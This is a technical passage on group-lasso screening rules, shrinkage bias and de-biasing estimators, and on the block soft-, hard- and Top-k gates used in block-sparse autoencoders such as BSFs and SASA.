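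The assumption can fail, so the strong rule sometimes discards a block that belongs in the model. Liang and colleagues therefore check the optimality condition of every discarded block after solving the reduced problem, and solve again if any block violates it. They also keep a list of blocks that were active at earlier values of λ and update those first. Their package was roughly 30 to 300 times faster than the older SGL package, and they say one major reason is that SGL doesn't use a strong rule.

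Safe rules never discard an active block. Many of them use the dual problem, whose solution d* is the final residual divided by λ. If ‖A_gᵀd*‖ < w_g, block g is zero, but d* is unknown until the problem is solved. Such a rule therefore finds a region that must contain d* and discards a block if the inequality holds everywhere in that region.

One way to find the region is to start from the solution at the previous λ′. Lu presents such a rule for the group lasso, which uses a bound on how far the dual solution can move as λ changes. Ndiaye, Fercoq and colleagues (2016), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Sparsity Enforcing Penalties*, object that such rules require the exact previous solution, which practitioners almost never have. The guarantee no longer holds with an approximate solution.

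Their own rule works with any current coefficients z. It divides the residual by λ and, if necessary, scales it down until ‖A_gᵀd‖ ≤ w_g for every block. The resulting vector d gives a lower bound on the minimum of the group lasso objective. The duality gap is the difference between the objective at z and this bound, and d* must lie within a distance of

ρ = √(2 · gap) / λ

from d. With weights of 1, block g is therefore certain to be zero if

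‖A_gᵀd‖ + ρ‖A_g‖ < 1

where ‖A_g‖ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of A_gᵀA_g.

The proximal gradient iterations of the two-block example illustrate the rule. After the first iteration, the gap is 0.74 and ρ is 0.61, so the left side for the second block is 0.41 + 0.61 = 1.02, slightly too large to discard the block. After the second iteration, the gap is 0.10 and ρ is 0.22, so the left side falls to 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72. The algorithm can now drop the second block permanently, although the first block's length is still 2.56 rather than 3.

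As the gap shrinks, the rule discards more blocks. *Safe Screening Rules for Group SLOPE* (2025) proves that a similar rule, for a related penalty that assigns larger weights to longer blocks, removes every inactive block after a finite number of iterations. But safe rules discard fewer blocks because they must never discard an active one. Yang and Hastie chose the strong rule for their software because it left far fewer blocks to process than the safe rules they considered and was almost always correct. In one of their large simulations with highly correlated columns, however, even the strong rule kept many blocks from the start, and their package lost its usual speed advantage.

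## Shrinkage bias and the estimators that reduce it

All of these algorithms converge to the exact minimum of the group lasso objective, but the coefficients at that minimum are systematically too small. Suppose the columns of A are orthonormal, and let μ be a block's true coefficients. The least-squares estimate of the block is u = μ + noise, where the noise in each coordinate is independent with standard deviation σ. Block soft-thresholding then shortens u by θ.

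With θ = 2, this loss is 40% for a block of length 5, 10% for one of length 20 and 1% for one of length 200. The relative error θ/‖u‖ vanishes as blocks get stronger, but the absolute error doesn't. For a very strong block, the average estimate is

μ − θ μ/‖μ‖

which falls short of the truth by θ. Because the noise has no preferred direction, the average estimate lies on the line through μ for weak blocks too. The bias therefore affects a block's length but not its average direction.

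*Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari, 2011) shows that the expected squared error of a block rises towards bσ² + θ² as the block's true length grows. The first term is the noise in u, and the second is the squared bias.

### Why the threshold can't simply be lower

A smaller θ would reduce the bias, but θ has to exceed the length of the noise in empty blocks, about σ√b. The earlier example had 1,000 blocks of 16 coefficients, with σ = 1 and a threshold of 6.3. At that threshold, a strong block has an expected squared error of 16 + 39 = 55, compared with 16 for least squares.

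The group lasso easily finds the block whose 16 true coefficients all equal 2. The block's true length is 8, but soft-thresholding cuts its u from a typical length of 8.9 to about 2.7, a third of the true length.

The lasso applies its threshold of 4 to each coordinate, so a block of 16 strong, equal coefficients shrinks by 4 in every coordinate and by 16 in length. The lasso's expected squared error is then 16 · (1 + 16) = 272, about five times the group lasso's 55. If the block instead has one strong coefficient and 15 zeros, the lasso's error is 17, while the group lasso's is still 55. Grouping reduces the bias when the signal is spread over the block and increases it when the signal is concentrated.

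If columns in different blocks are correlated, the bias also affects which blocks are selected, because other blocks can fit part of the signal that the penalty removes from a strong block. Huang and colleagues describe how the lasso selects unimportant variables to compensate for overshrinking large coefficients, and they expect the group lasso to behave similarly.

When only squared error matters, the best threshold is lower. For large blocks, Donoho and colleagues find that it approaches (1 − ε)σ√b, where ε is the fraction of blocks that are active. This is slightly below the typical length of the noise in a block, so most empty blocks stay nonzero, but very short. Even with this threshold, the worst-case error per coordinate is (2ε − ε²)σ², compared with εσ² for an oracle that knows which blocks are active. If 5% of the blocks are active, the two errors are 0.0975σ² and 0.05σ².

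### Rules that shrink strong blocks less

Several other rules also set a block to zero when ‖u‖ ≤ θ and otherwise keep the direction of u, but they shrink strong blocks less. The table gives the output length for θ = 2 and four input lengths. The column for length 5 is the running example u = (3, 4).

| Rule | Length of the result above θ | 2.1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block soft | ‖u‖ − θ | 0.10 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
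| James–Stein type | ‖u‖ − θ²/‖u‖ | 0.20 | 1.67 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| Group SCAD, γ = 4 | ‖u‖ − θ up to 2θ, then 1.5‖u‖ − 2θ up to 4θ, then ‖u‖ | 0.10 | 1 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Group MCP, γ = 3 | 1.5(‖u‖ − θ) up to 3θ, then ‖u‖ | 0.15 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Block hard | ‖u‖ | 2.1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The James–Stein rule multiplies u by 1 − θ²/‖u‖². *A Variational View on Statistical Multiscale Estimation* (2021) expresses it as block soft-thresholding with the data-dependent threshold θ²/‖u‖. For θ = 2 and u = (3, 4), this threshold is 0.8, and it tends to zero as u gets longer.

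The original version, for blocks of at least three coefficients, sets θ² = (b − 2)σ². With 16 coefficients and σ = 1, the threshold is 3.7, and about 60% of empty blocks exceed it. But most of these are short, and the expected squared error of an empty block is only 1.2, compared with 16 for least squares. Donoho and colleagues prove that the worst-case error per coordinate is at most ε + 2/b when σ = 1, so the error approaches the oracle's as blocks grow.

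They also consider noiseless recovery from random measurements with approximate message passing, an algorithm that applies a thresholding rule at every iteration. The number of measurements it needs per unknown equals the rule's worst-case error per coordinate at σ = 1. When blocks are large and 5% of them are active, the algorithm therefore needs almost twice as many measurements with block soft-thresholding as with the James–Stein rule.

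Keeping empty blocks at exactly zero requires a larger θ. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) gives θ² ≈ 4.5bσ² as the best choice for a standard function estimation problem, so the threshold is just over twice the typical length of the noise. With this larger θ, a block's expected error is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below that of least squares.

Group MCP applies the minimax concave penalty, which Zhang proposed in 2010 for single coefficients, to the length of each block. Writing t for that length, the penalty is

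θt − t²/(2γ) for t ≤ γθ, and γθ²/2 for t > γθ

The penalty's slope starts at θ, like the group lasso's, but falls steadily and reaches zero at t = γθ. In the running example with γ = 3, the best t minimizes ½(t − 5)² + 2t − t²/6. Setting the derivative to zero gives t − 5 + 2 − t/3 = 0, so t = 4.5. A block longer than 6 keeps its full length because the penalty is flat there.

Huang and colleagues point out that group MCP becomes block soft-thresholding as γ grows and block hard-thresholding as γ falls to 1. Group SCAD uses Fan and Li's 2001 smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty. The penalty's slope stays at θ for small block norms before falling, so group SCAD shrinks weak blocks just as the group lasso does and does not approach hard-thresholding in any limit.

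Some concave penalties reduce the bias without eliminating it. *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026) contrasts MCP with a penalty that grows like the logarithm of the coefficient. The logarithm never becomes flat, so some bias remains at every length, but it decreases as the length grows.

### The cost of removing the bias

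If a rule gives zero at ‖u‖ = θ and almost the full length for strong blocks, its output must grow faster than its input over some range in between. No convex penalty can produce such a rule, because the proximal operator of a convex penalty never moves two inputs further apart. With a nonconvex penalty and correlated columns, the objective may have several local minima, and the result can depend on where the algorithm starts.

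Faster growth in the output also magnifies noise near the threshold. If the length of u changes by 0.1 just above θ, the output's length changes by 0.1 under block soft-thresholding, by 0.15 under group MCP with γ = 3, and by about 0.2 under the James–Stein rule. SCAD also has a slope of 1.5, but only for input lengths between 2θ and 4θ. Hard-thresholding is discontinuous. With θ = 2, an input of length 1.99 becomes zero, while one of length 2.01 is unchanged.

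Hard-thresholding also keeps a false block at its full length, whereas soft-thresholding leaves only a short remainder. Soft-thresholding can therefore use a lower threshold. The table illustrates this tradeoff for a single coefficient, the easiest case to calculate, and gives the expected squared error for three true values with σ = 1.

| Rule | True value 0 | True value 3 | True value 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
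| Soft, threshold 3 | 0.0004 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Soft, threshold 2 | 0.012 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Hard, threshold 3 | 0.029 | 5.0 | 1 |

Soft-thresholding at 2 has a smaller error than hard-thresholding at 3 for empty and borderline coefficients, but a larger error for strong ones. It also selects more empty coefficients, since 4.6% of them exceed 2 in magnitude and only 0.3% exceed 3.

Donoho and colleagues compare the worst-case errors of thresholding rules on single coefficients, with each rule at its best thresholds. Soft-thresholding has its largest error on infinitely strong coefficients and hard-thresholding on moderate ones. Over the range they studied, hard-thresholding has the larger worst-case error. Firm thresholding, the rule that MCP gives for a single coefficient, has a smaller worst-case error than both. If 5% of the coefficients are non-zero, its worst-case error is 0.192, compared with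 0.203 for soft-thresholding and 0.184 for the best possible rule. Removing the bias thus helps a lot if the signals are strong, but much less if their strength is unknown and the goal is to limit the worst-case error.

### Refitting the selected blocks

Another approach keeps the convex penalty and corrects its result in a second stage. The simplest correction uses the group lasso only to choose blocks, then fits those blocks by least squares. If all columns are orthonormal, the second stage returns u for every selected block, so the whole procedure is block hard-thresholding, with the same jump at the threshold.

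Deledalle, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Block based refitting in ℓ12 sparse regularisation*, study image restoration, where a block holds the horizontal and vertical change in brightness at one pixel. The penalty reduces the contrast of the restored image. Least-squares refitting restores the contrast and works well for blocks of one coefficient, but with larger blocks, whose coefficients interact, it brings back too much noise, especially where brightness changes gradually.

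One remedy is to keep each block's direction from the first stage and refit only its length. For ten selected blocks of 16 coefficients, this leaves ten numbers to estimate instead of 160. Deledalle and colleagues consider a fixed direction too strict and penalise departures from it instead. With ẑ_g for the first-stage estimate, their penalty on the refitted block z_g is

λ‖z_g‖(1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between z_g and ẑ_g. A block can grow along its original direction at no cost, while at a right angle the penalty equals the group lasso's. The penalty is convex, and the refitted solution never fits the data worse than the original.

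### Reweighting the penalty

The adaptive group lasso solves the problem twice and uses the first solution to set the weights for the second. *Ultra high dimensional generalized additive model* (2020) gives the usual choice:

w_g = 1/‖ẑ_g‖, or infinity if ẑ_g is zero

Strong blocks get small weights and therefore little shrinkage. In the running example, the first stage at θ = 2 shortens (3, 4) to length 3. If the second stage uses λ = 4, its threshold for this block is 4/3, and the final length is 3.67. A block whose u has length 2.5 is shortened to 0.5 in the first stage, so its second-stage threshold is 8 and it is set to zero. If the weights came from the unshrunk lengths ‖u‖ instead, the threshold would be 4/‖u‖, which gives the James–Stein rule for θ = 2.

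The second stage thus removes weak false blocks and reduces the bias of strong blocks. Wei and Huang (2010), in *Consistent group selection in high-dimensional linear regression*, prove that, under certain conditions, the probability that the second stage selects exactly the right blocks tends to 1 as the data grow. The group lasso alone does not generally have this property and tends to select too many blocks. But if the first stage misses a block, that block gets an infinite weight and the second stage can't recover it.

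### Confidence regions from a de-biased estimate

Neither refitting nor reweighting measures the uncertainty in a block's coefficients. Ordinary confidence regions assume an estimate centred on the truth, and *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) calls the lasso unsuitable for traditional inference because of its bias. For example, with b = 2 and σ = 1, a disc of radius 2.45 around u contains μ 95% of the time, but a disc of the same radius around the soft-thresholded estimate at θ = 2 contains a strong block's μ only about 58% of the time.

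Mitra and Zhang (2014), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity in Group Inference*, correct the estimate by adding back what the residual still contains about the block:

z̃_g = ẑ_g + (S_gᵀA_g)⁻¹ S_gᵀ(y − Aẑ)

The matrix S_g approximates the part of A_g that the other blocks' columns cannot reproduce. If the columns are orthonormal, S_g equals A_g. In the running example, the residual's inner products with the block's columns are then (1.2, 1.6), and adding these to the shrunken estimate (1.8, 2.4) restores (3, 4). The correction also makes zero blocks non-zero, so the de-biased estimate is useful for measuring uncertainty rather than selecting blocks.

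With more columns than observations, S_g can't be orthogonal to all the other blocks, so the error of z̃_g has two parts, noise and a remainder that depends on how badly the first stage estimated the other blocks. If the remainder is negligible, the squared length of the error, suitably scaled, follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives an elliptical confidence region for the whole block. The method needs an estimate of σ, which Mitra and Zhang obtain together with ẑ from the scaled group lasso. The active blocks don't need a minimum strength, because the method doesn't rely on having selected the right ones.

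Such corrections already existed for single coefficients. According to Mitra and Zhang, extending the error bounds for those corrections directly to a block of b coefficients would require about b times as many observations. Their method avoids this when the signal is group-sparse. Suppose s of p coefficients are active, and they lie in k of G blocks. If the blocks are similar in size, the method requires s + k log G to be small compared with √n, where n is the number of observations, whereas single-coefficient methods require this of s log p. With 10 of 1,000 blocks active and 16 coefficients in each block, s + k log G is about 230 and s log p is about 1,550.

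*Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) makes a similar correction to a whole Bayesian posterior distribution and outlines an extension to groups.

### A simulation with curved effects

Breheny and Huang (2012), in *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models*, fit group MCP and group SCAD by block coordinate descent, replacing the block soft-threshold with the rules in the table above. In one simulation, they generated 200 observations of 100 variables, of which six affected the outcome: two linearly, two along a parabola and two along a decaying exponential. Six spline functions represented each variable, giving 100 blocks of six columns. The noise had standard deviation 1, and cross-validation chose λ. The averages over 1,000 data sets were:

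| Method | Error of the fitted means | Variables selected (6 are real) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.73 | 31.5 |
| Group lasso | 0.59 | 29.3 |
| Group SCAD, γ = 4 | 0.52 | 23.1 |
| Group MCP, γ = 3 | 0.50 | 10.4 |

The error is the root mean square difference between the true and estimated means of the outcome. Using blocks lowered it by 0.14, and replacing the group lasso with group MCP lowered it by a further 0.09. The two penalties differ more in which variables they select. Under the group lasso, cross-validation can reduce the shrinkage of the six real variables only by lowering λ, which also selects more than 20 false ones. Group MCP can leave strong blocks unshrunk at a higher λ.

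A second simulation modeled a genetic study in which three of 500 variants had real effects. On average, the group lasso found 2.6 of the three and selected 15.5 variants with no effect, while group MCP found 2.4 and selected only 4.0 with no effect.

### When shrinkage helps

A third simulation by Breheny and Huang varied the signal strength, using 100 observations and 100 blocks, five of which were active with four coefficients each. When the coefficients were small, all three group methods had similar errors. As the coefficients grew, group MCP and group SCAD approached the best achievable error, while the group lasso got worse.

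Weak blocks benefit from shrinkage because noise makes u too long on average. Donoho and colleagues give the best fixed multiplier for u, if the true length were known:

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + bσ²)

For 16 coefficients equal to 2 and σ = 1, the best multiplier is 0.8. Soft-thresholding at 6.3 multiplies a typical u by only 0.3, so it shrinks this block far too much. If the coefficients equal 0.5 instead, the best multiplier is 0.2 and the expected squared error is 3.2. Setting the block to zero gives an error of 4, while the unbiased estimate, unshrunk u, gives 16.

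Best subset selection chooses a fixed number of variables and doesn't shrink their coefficients. Comparisons with the lasso show the same pattern for single coefficients. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), the lasso was more accurate than best subset selection when the signal was weak relative to the noise and less accurate when it was strong. The crossover point depended on the number of observations, the number of variables and the correlations among the variables. The time limit on the subset search may have hurt its results at high signal strength, so the lasso's disadvantage there could be larger than measured. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) adds shrinkage to subset selection to improve its accuracy when the signal is weak.

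The relaxed lasso, which has a separate setting for how much of the lasso's shrinkage to keep after selection, was the most accurate method overall in the *Extended Comparisons*. A block version could average the group lasso estimate with the refitted one. For u = (3, 4), equal weights would give a vector of length 4, and cross-validation could move the length towards 3 when the data are noisy or towards 5 when they are not.

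Shrinkage can also help when several correlated blocks carry nearly the same information. Breheny and Huang predicted the activity of one gene in 120 rats from 5,000 others, representing each with three spline functions. Group MCP selected a single gene, with a coefficient vector of length 1.83. The group lasso shrank that gene's coefficient vector to length 0.22 and spread the prediction over 18 genes. The group lasso had a slightly lower cross-validation error, 0.092 versus 0.099, but the difference was well within random variation. For a diagnostic test that has to measure every selected gene, the single-gene model would be cheaper and about as accurate.

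## Which operator gates a subspace-valued latent

The shrinkage described in the last section comes from block soft-thresholding, so it affects an autoencoder only if the autoencoder uses that operator as its gate. Most autoencoders with subspace-valued latents use a different gate. The table shows the results of applying three possible gates to blocks of pre-activations with norms 5, 2.5 and 1.41.

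| Gate | (3, 4) | (−2, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block soft-thresholding, θ = 2 | (1.8, 2.4) | (−0.4, 0.3) | (0, 0) |
| Block hard-thresholding, θ = 2 | (3, 4) | (−2, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Block Top-k, k = 1 | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last two both follow from counting the active blocks. If each active block adds a penalty of λ, keeping block g unchanged removes a misfit of ½‖u_g‖², so it lowers the total only if ‖u_g‖ > √(2λ). This rule is block hard-thresholding. If instead at most k blocks may be active, the misfit is half the sum of the squared lengths of the dropped blocks, so the best choice is to keep the k longest. Block Top-k is therefore the projection onto codes with at most k active blocks.

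Hard-thresholding uses a fixed cut-off, while the cut-off in Top-k depends on the lengths of the other blocks. If all three blocks in the table doubled in length, hard-thresholding at 2 would keep all of them, but Top-k would still keep only the first.

### Block Top-k in SASA and two of the BSFs

The Vanilla BSF is the simplest of the three designs by Fel and colleagues. Its forward pass is

u = Wy + c,  z = TopK(u),  ŷ = Az

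where TopK keeps the k longest blocks of u. Training minimises the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖², with no sparsity penalty because the gate already fixes the number of active blocks. The encoder and decoder are separate, and the squared entries of each decoder block may sum to at most 1. Without this limit, a block could have a longer code and a smaller decoder with the same reconstruction, and its rank in the gate would be arbitrary.

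All three BSFs also have an auxiliary loss, which trains the k longest unselected blocks to reconstruct the residual that the selected blocks leave. Its weight is 1/k.

The Grassmannian BSF keeps the columns of each decoder block orthonormal and uses them in the encoder too:

u_g = γA_gᵀy

The positive number γ is learned and shared by all blocks. Gradient updates gradually disturb the orthonormality, so the training code restores it every 20 steps. The length of A_gᵀy equals the length of the projection of y onto the block's subspace, so Top-k chooses the k subspaces that individually capture the most of y. If all the subspaces were mutually orthogonal and γ were 1, this would give the best possible reconstruction with k blocks. Because γ multiplies every block equally, it does not affect which blocks the gate selects. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram,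 2026) omits it.

SASA has the same gate with a free encoder, but adds a penalty on each block's combined encoder and decoder. With W_g for the encoder rows of block g, the loss of Dalili and Mahdavi is

average of ‖y − ŷ‖₂² + λ_dim Σ‖A_gW_g‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm. This term acts on the weights during training and never on the code, so the forward pass is still block Top-k. The decoder columns have unit length but need not be orthogonal. The GPT-2 model has 4,096 blocks of six coordinates, of which 20 are active for each token, and the Mistral model has 4,096 blocks of eight.

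Unlike the BSFs' auxiliary loss, SASA's selects single coordinates. From those that have been inactive for many training steps, it takes the ones with the largest signed pre-activations. The auxiliary code is therefore not block-sparse, although this matters only during training.

The Mistral model also departs from Top-k. During training, it selects blocks across a whole batch of tokens. At inference, it keeps every block whose length exceeds a fixed threshold, which Dalili and Mahdavi calibrated on a large text corpus. This inference rule is block hard-thresholding, so the number of active blocks can vary from token to token.

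Ranking blocks by length is harder when they differ in size, because larger blocks tend to be longer. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried dividing each length by √b_g, the factor in the group lasso's usual weights, and subtracting an amount proportional to b_g. They also tried replacing Top-k with a threshold and a penalty on the number of active units.

### Two versions of the Group Lasso BSF

The third BSF, as Fel and colleagues describe it, uses block soft-thresholding:

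z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖u_g‖, 0) u_g, with u = Wy + c

Each block has its own learned threshold θ_g. The loss adds λΣ‖z_g‖₂ to the squared error and the auxiliary term.

Despite its name, this differs slightly from the group lasso because the threshold θ_g is separate from the penalty weight λ, which would determine the threshold in the group lasso. Fel and colleagues also apply the penalty only while the number of active blocks exceeds a target, because this controls sparsity better than adjusting λ alone. Below the target, the loss has no ℓ1/ℓ2 term, but the gate still shortens every surviving block by θ_g.

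The released code seems to work differently. Goodfire, the company where the BSFs originated, published code for training them. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used a fixed copy of it as a baseline for their own method, which trains blocks with the help of object labels. According to their appendix, the released Group Lasso class has the gate

z_g = u_g if ‖u_g‖ > θ_g, and 0 otherwise

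This is block hard-thresholding. The loss adds λ times the average number of active blocks, not the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm. Training adjusts λ to reach a target of 16 active blocks in their description.

A hard threshold is difficult to train by gradient descent because the derivative of the code with respect to θ_g is zero almost everywhere. A small change in θ_g usually leaves the code unchanged and occasionally switches a block on or off. The released implementation replaces this derivative with a smooth approximation that is largest when a block's length is close to its threshold. In effect, the released class is a block version of the JumpReLU autoencoder by Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

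It is unclear which version produced the published results for the Group Lasso BSF. The paper plots the soft-threshold and attributes one of its findings to shrinkage, which suggests that the experiments used it. But Chang and Krutsylo describe the released code, which may have changed after the experiments. By their account, a "Group Lasso BSF" trained with the released class does not apply the shrinkage that its name implies.

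Chang and Krutsylo report that the released Grassmannian class also differs from the paper by using one multiplier per block instead of a single γ. Unlike γ, these multipliers can change which blocks are selected. If two blocks capture the same amount of y, the one with the larger multiplier ranks higher.

### Earlier group autoencoders

Block soft-thresholding was an autoencoder gate well before the BSFs. Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021) used it in *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* and called it "Group ReLU", although it allows negative coefficients. Their encoder applies it to Aᵀy, and their decoder reuses A. The loss is the squared error alone, since a fixed threshold already provides the sparsity. They proved that gradient descent brings A close to the dictionary that generated the data if training starts near that dictionary and several other conditions hold.

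Other early versions kept the ordinary ReLU and changed only the loss, replacing the ℓ1 norm with the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm, so they have no block gate. A block is zero only if all its pre-activations are zero or negative, and the loss only encourages this during training. As in the group lasso, the penalty does little to push a weak coordinate to zero while its block is active.

### A prior that leads to the block count

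Fel and colleagues justify counting blocks with a statistical model. In the model, an activation is y = Az plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. Each block is zero with probability 1 − p and active with probability p, and an active block's code is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability concentrated at zero and the slab is the flat density over the ball.

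The most probable code given y minimises the negative logarithm of the posterior, which has two parts up to a constant:

- The noise contributes ‖y − Az‖²/(2σ²).
- The prior contributes −log(1 − p) for each inactive block and −log(p/V) for each active one, where V is the volume of the ball.

Activating a block therefore adds log((1 − p)V/p), regardless of where its code lies in the ball. Multiplying everything by σ² gives

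minimise over z: ½‖y − Az‖₂² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p)

For a single block with orthonormal columns, the solution is hard-thresholding at √(2λ), and the threshold is higher for blocks that are active less often. For example, if a block has two coordinates and is active 1% of the time, with σ = 1 and R = 20, then λ is 11.7 and the threshold is 4.84.

The exact value of λ depends on the choice of units, because the formula compares a probability at zero with a density elsewhere. Expressing the same activations in units ten times as large, so that σ = 0.1 and R = 2, lowers the threshold from 4.84σ to 3.78σ. A better rule is to keep the block when it is more likely to be active than inactive. For a code well inside the ball, this replaces V with V/(2πσ²)^(b/2), and the threshold becomes 4.45σ in both units. The gate is a hard threshold on length under either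 rule, so the argument for counting blocks still holds.

Other slabs lead to other penalties. A Gaussian slab adds a squared penalty on the active blocks, which shrinks each of them by a constant factor. Fel and colleagues note that a Laplace slab, whose density is proportional to exp(−τ‖z_g‖), gives the group lasso. Strictly, this requires removing the spike. The prior then contributes τ‖z_g‖ for every block, and multiplying by σ² gives the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty with λ = σ²τ. If the spike remains, activating a block also adds a fixed penalty, and the resulting gate shortens the blocks it keeps and jumps at its threshold.

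The choice between hard and soft thresholds depends on what lengths we expect active codes to have. Under the group lasso's prior, short codes are more likely than long ones in the same direction. If a feature forms a circle around the origin, all its codes have the same length, so there is little reason to shrink them towards zero.

Even with the right prior, minimising over all sets of active blocks is too hard in general. Fel and colleagues present their three designs as different approximations to this problem. The Vanilla BSF constrains the number of active blocks, the Grassmannian BSF also constrains the dictionary, and the Group Lasso BSF replaces the count with a convex surrogate.

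### Gates that depend only on length

The axes inside a block are arbitrary, which restricts the gate as well as the penalty. If Q rotates or reflects a block's axes, u_g becomes Qu_g and A_g becomes A_gQᵀ. The reconstruction stays the same only if the gate's output transforms the same way as its input, so that gate(Qu_g) = Q gate(u_g).

Now choose the reflection that leaves u_g in place and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. The gate's output must stay in place too, so it lies on the line through u_g. Any two vectors of equal length can also be rotated into each other, so the multiplier can depend only on length:

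gate(u_g) = m(‖u_g‖) · u_g

For block hard-thresholding, m is 0 or 1. For block soft-thresholding, it is max(1 − θ/‖u_g‖, 0). For Top-k, it is again 0 or 1 but also depends on the lengths of the other blocks. Fel and colleagues make the corresponding argument for penalties. Rotations and reflections can turn a code into any other vector of the same length, so a penalty that they don't change can depend only on that length.

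As with the group lasso penalty, other changes of coordinates can still matter. In the Vanilla BSF, doubling one code coordinate and halving the matching decoder column would leave the block's reconstruction unchanged but could raise the block's rank relative to other blocks.

An ordinary ReLU violates the rotation condition because it treats each coordinate separately. It also makes every coefficient non-negative, which confines a block's contribution to the cone between its decoder columns. With two coordinates, this cone covers at most half of the plane, or a quarter if the columns are perpendicular. If the columns are orthonormal, the ReLU leaves a quarter of a circle centred on the origin unchanged, moves half of it onto the axes and sets the remaining quarter to zero. A block could cover the whole plane with a second pair of columns pointing the opposite way, but that doubles its size.

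The BSFs and SASA therefore use signed codes. In their post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun write that removing the ReLU matters for every BSF variant.

Signed codes can also be useful for single directions. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that many concepts have two opposite sides, such as male and female, and that a non-negative latent can represent only one of them. Their AbsTopK gate keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. For the pre-activations (5, 2.5, 1.5, −3) and k = 2, TopK keeps 5 and 2.5, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −3. Block Top-k with blocks of size one is AbsTopK, so a Vanilla BSF with one-dimensional blocks is a signed autoencoder rather than the usual TopK one.

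### The encoder as one proximal step

The gates are also related to the algorithms that solve group-sparse problems. If proximal gradient descent starts from zero, the first residual is y, so the first step computes ηAᵀy and applies the proximal operator of the penalty. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun turned a sequence of such steps into the layers of a network and trained the matrices so that a few steps would give accurate codes. Fel and colleagues cite this work when they describe the forward pass of the Group Lasso BSF as one proximal gradient step.

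Zhu and colleagues show that the common scalar autoencoders have the same form by setting the step size to 1, taking one step from zero, and replacing Aᵀ and the constant offset with trained parameters. The penalty then determines the gate. The last column of the table gives the block counterparts.

| Sparsity term | Gate for single non-negative latents | Gate for signed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| λ times the sum of absolute values or block lengths | ReLU after subtracting λ | Block soft-thresholding at λ |
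| λ times the number of active latents or blocks | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) | Block hard-thresholding at √(2λ) |
| At most k active latents or blocks | TopK | Block Top-k |

This explains the form of the encoder, but one step is far from a solution. A decoder with the dimensions of SASA's GPT-2 model has 24,576 unit-length columns in 768 dimensions. The eigenvalues of AAᵀ sum to 24,576, so the largest is at least 32, and the usual step size 1/L is at most 1/32. One such step would give an isolated block at most 1/32 of its correct length. A step size of 1 gives the block the correct length immediately, but repeated steps of that size might not converge.

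The larger loss is that a single pass does no explaining away. In the earlier two-block example, it activated a block that contributed nothing to the signal. A trained encoder can correct that case because the two blocks have four independent columns, so a linear map can recover both codes exactly.

This is impossible with many more columns than dimensions. Suppose the encoder reads every block correctly when that block is active alone, so W_gA_g is the identity for each block. Because WA has rank at most 768, the entries that connect different blocks must have a mean square of at least 0.00126. If the decoder consisted of random subspaces and the encoder were its transpose, the mean square would be about 1/768, or 0.00130. Training can therefore hardly reduce the average interference, but it can shift the interference to pairs of blocks that rarely occur together.

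Theodosis and colleagues give conditions under which one pass still finds the right blocks. Suppose the dictionary is correct and each block has orthonormal columns. Let k blocks be active, with code lengths between B_min and B_max, and let m be the greatest length that A_gᵀA_h can give to a unit vector for any two different blocks. An inactive block then has a pre-activation no longer than kmB_max, while that of an active block is at least B_min − (k − 1)mB_max. A slightly sharpened version of their argument shows that a suitable threshold exists if

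B_min > (2k − 1) m B_max

With 20 active blocks of equal length, the guarantee requires m to be below 0.026. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically have an m of about 0.15, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a dictionary of this kind.

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all interference points in the same direction. If the interference is random, an inactive block typically has a pre-activation about 0.4 times as long as an active code. But with 4,096 blocks, the longest inactive pre-activation is about 0.8 times as long as an active code, and so is the shortest pre-activation among the 20 active blocks. Top-k would therefore occasionally select the wrong blocks even if all active codes were equally strong.

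Block orthogonal matching pursuit is slower but can do better, as it picks one block at a time and refits the signal before choosing the next. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a result that it finds the correct blocks in noiseless data if (2k − 1)m < 1, which is the one-pass condition without the ratio of B_min to B_max. For two active blocks and m = 0.1, the single pass is guaranteed to work only if the weaker code is more than 30% as long as the stronger one, while the guarantee for matching pursuit doesn't depend on their relative lengths. One pass is therefore most likely to miss weak blocks that occur alongside strong ones. Dalili and Mahdavi do not prove that their trained encoder selects the right blocks when several are active.

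More proximal steps would also make the codes more accurate but would take more compute, and Zhu and colleagues leave this to future work. Jerpelea and Ananthram change the selection rule instead. Their Tournament Top-k goes through the blocks from longest to shortest, skipping any that overlaps too much with an accepted block, until it has k blocks. A skipped block can still win for other inputs, but if the overlap between two blocks later exceeds a higher limit, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. The rule can remove a block that is long only because it overlaps a stronger one. However, it uses the overlap between subspaces rather than the residual, as a refit would, so it can also remove an overlapping block that really is active.

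### Which operators are in use

| Autoencoder | Gate | Terms added to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | Block Top-k | Auxiliary loss |
| Grassmannian BSF | Block Top-k | Auxiliary loss |
| SASA on GPT-2 | Block Top-k | Nuclear norm, auxiliary loss |
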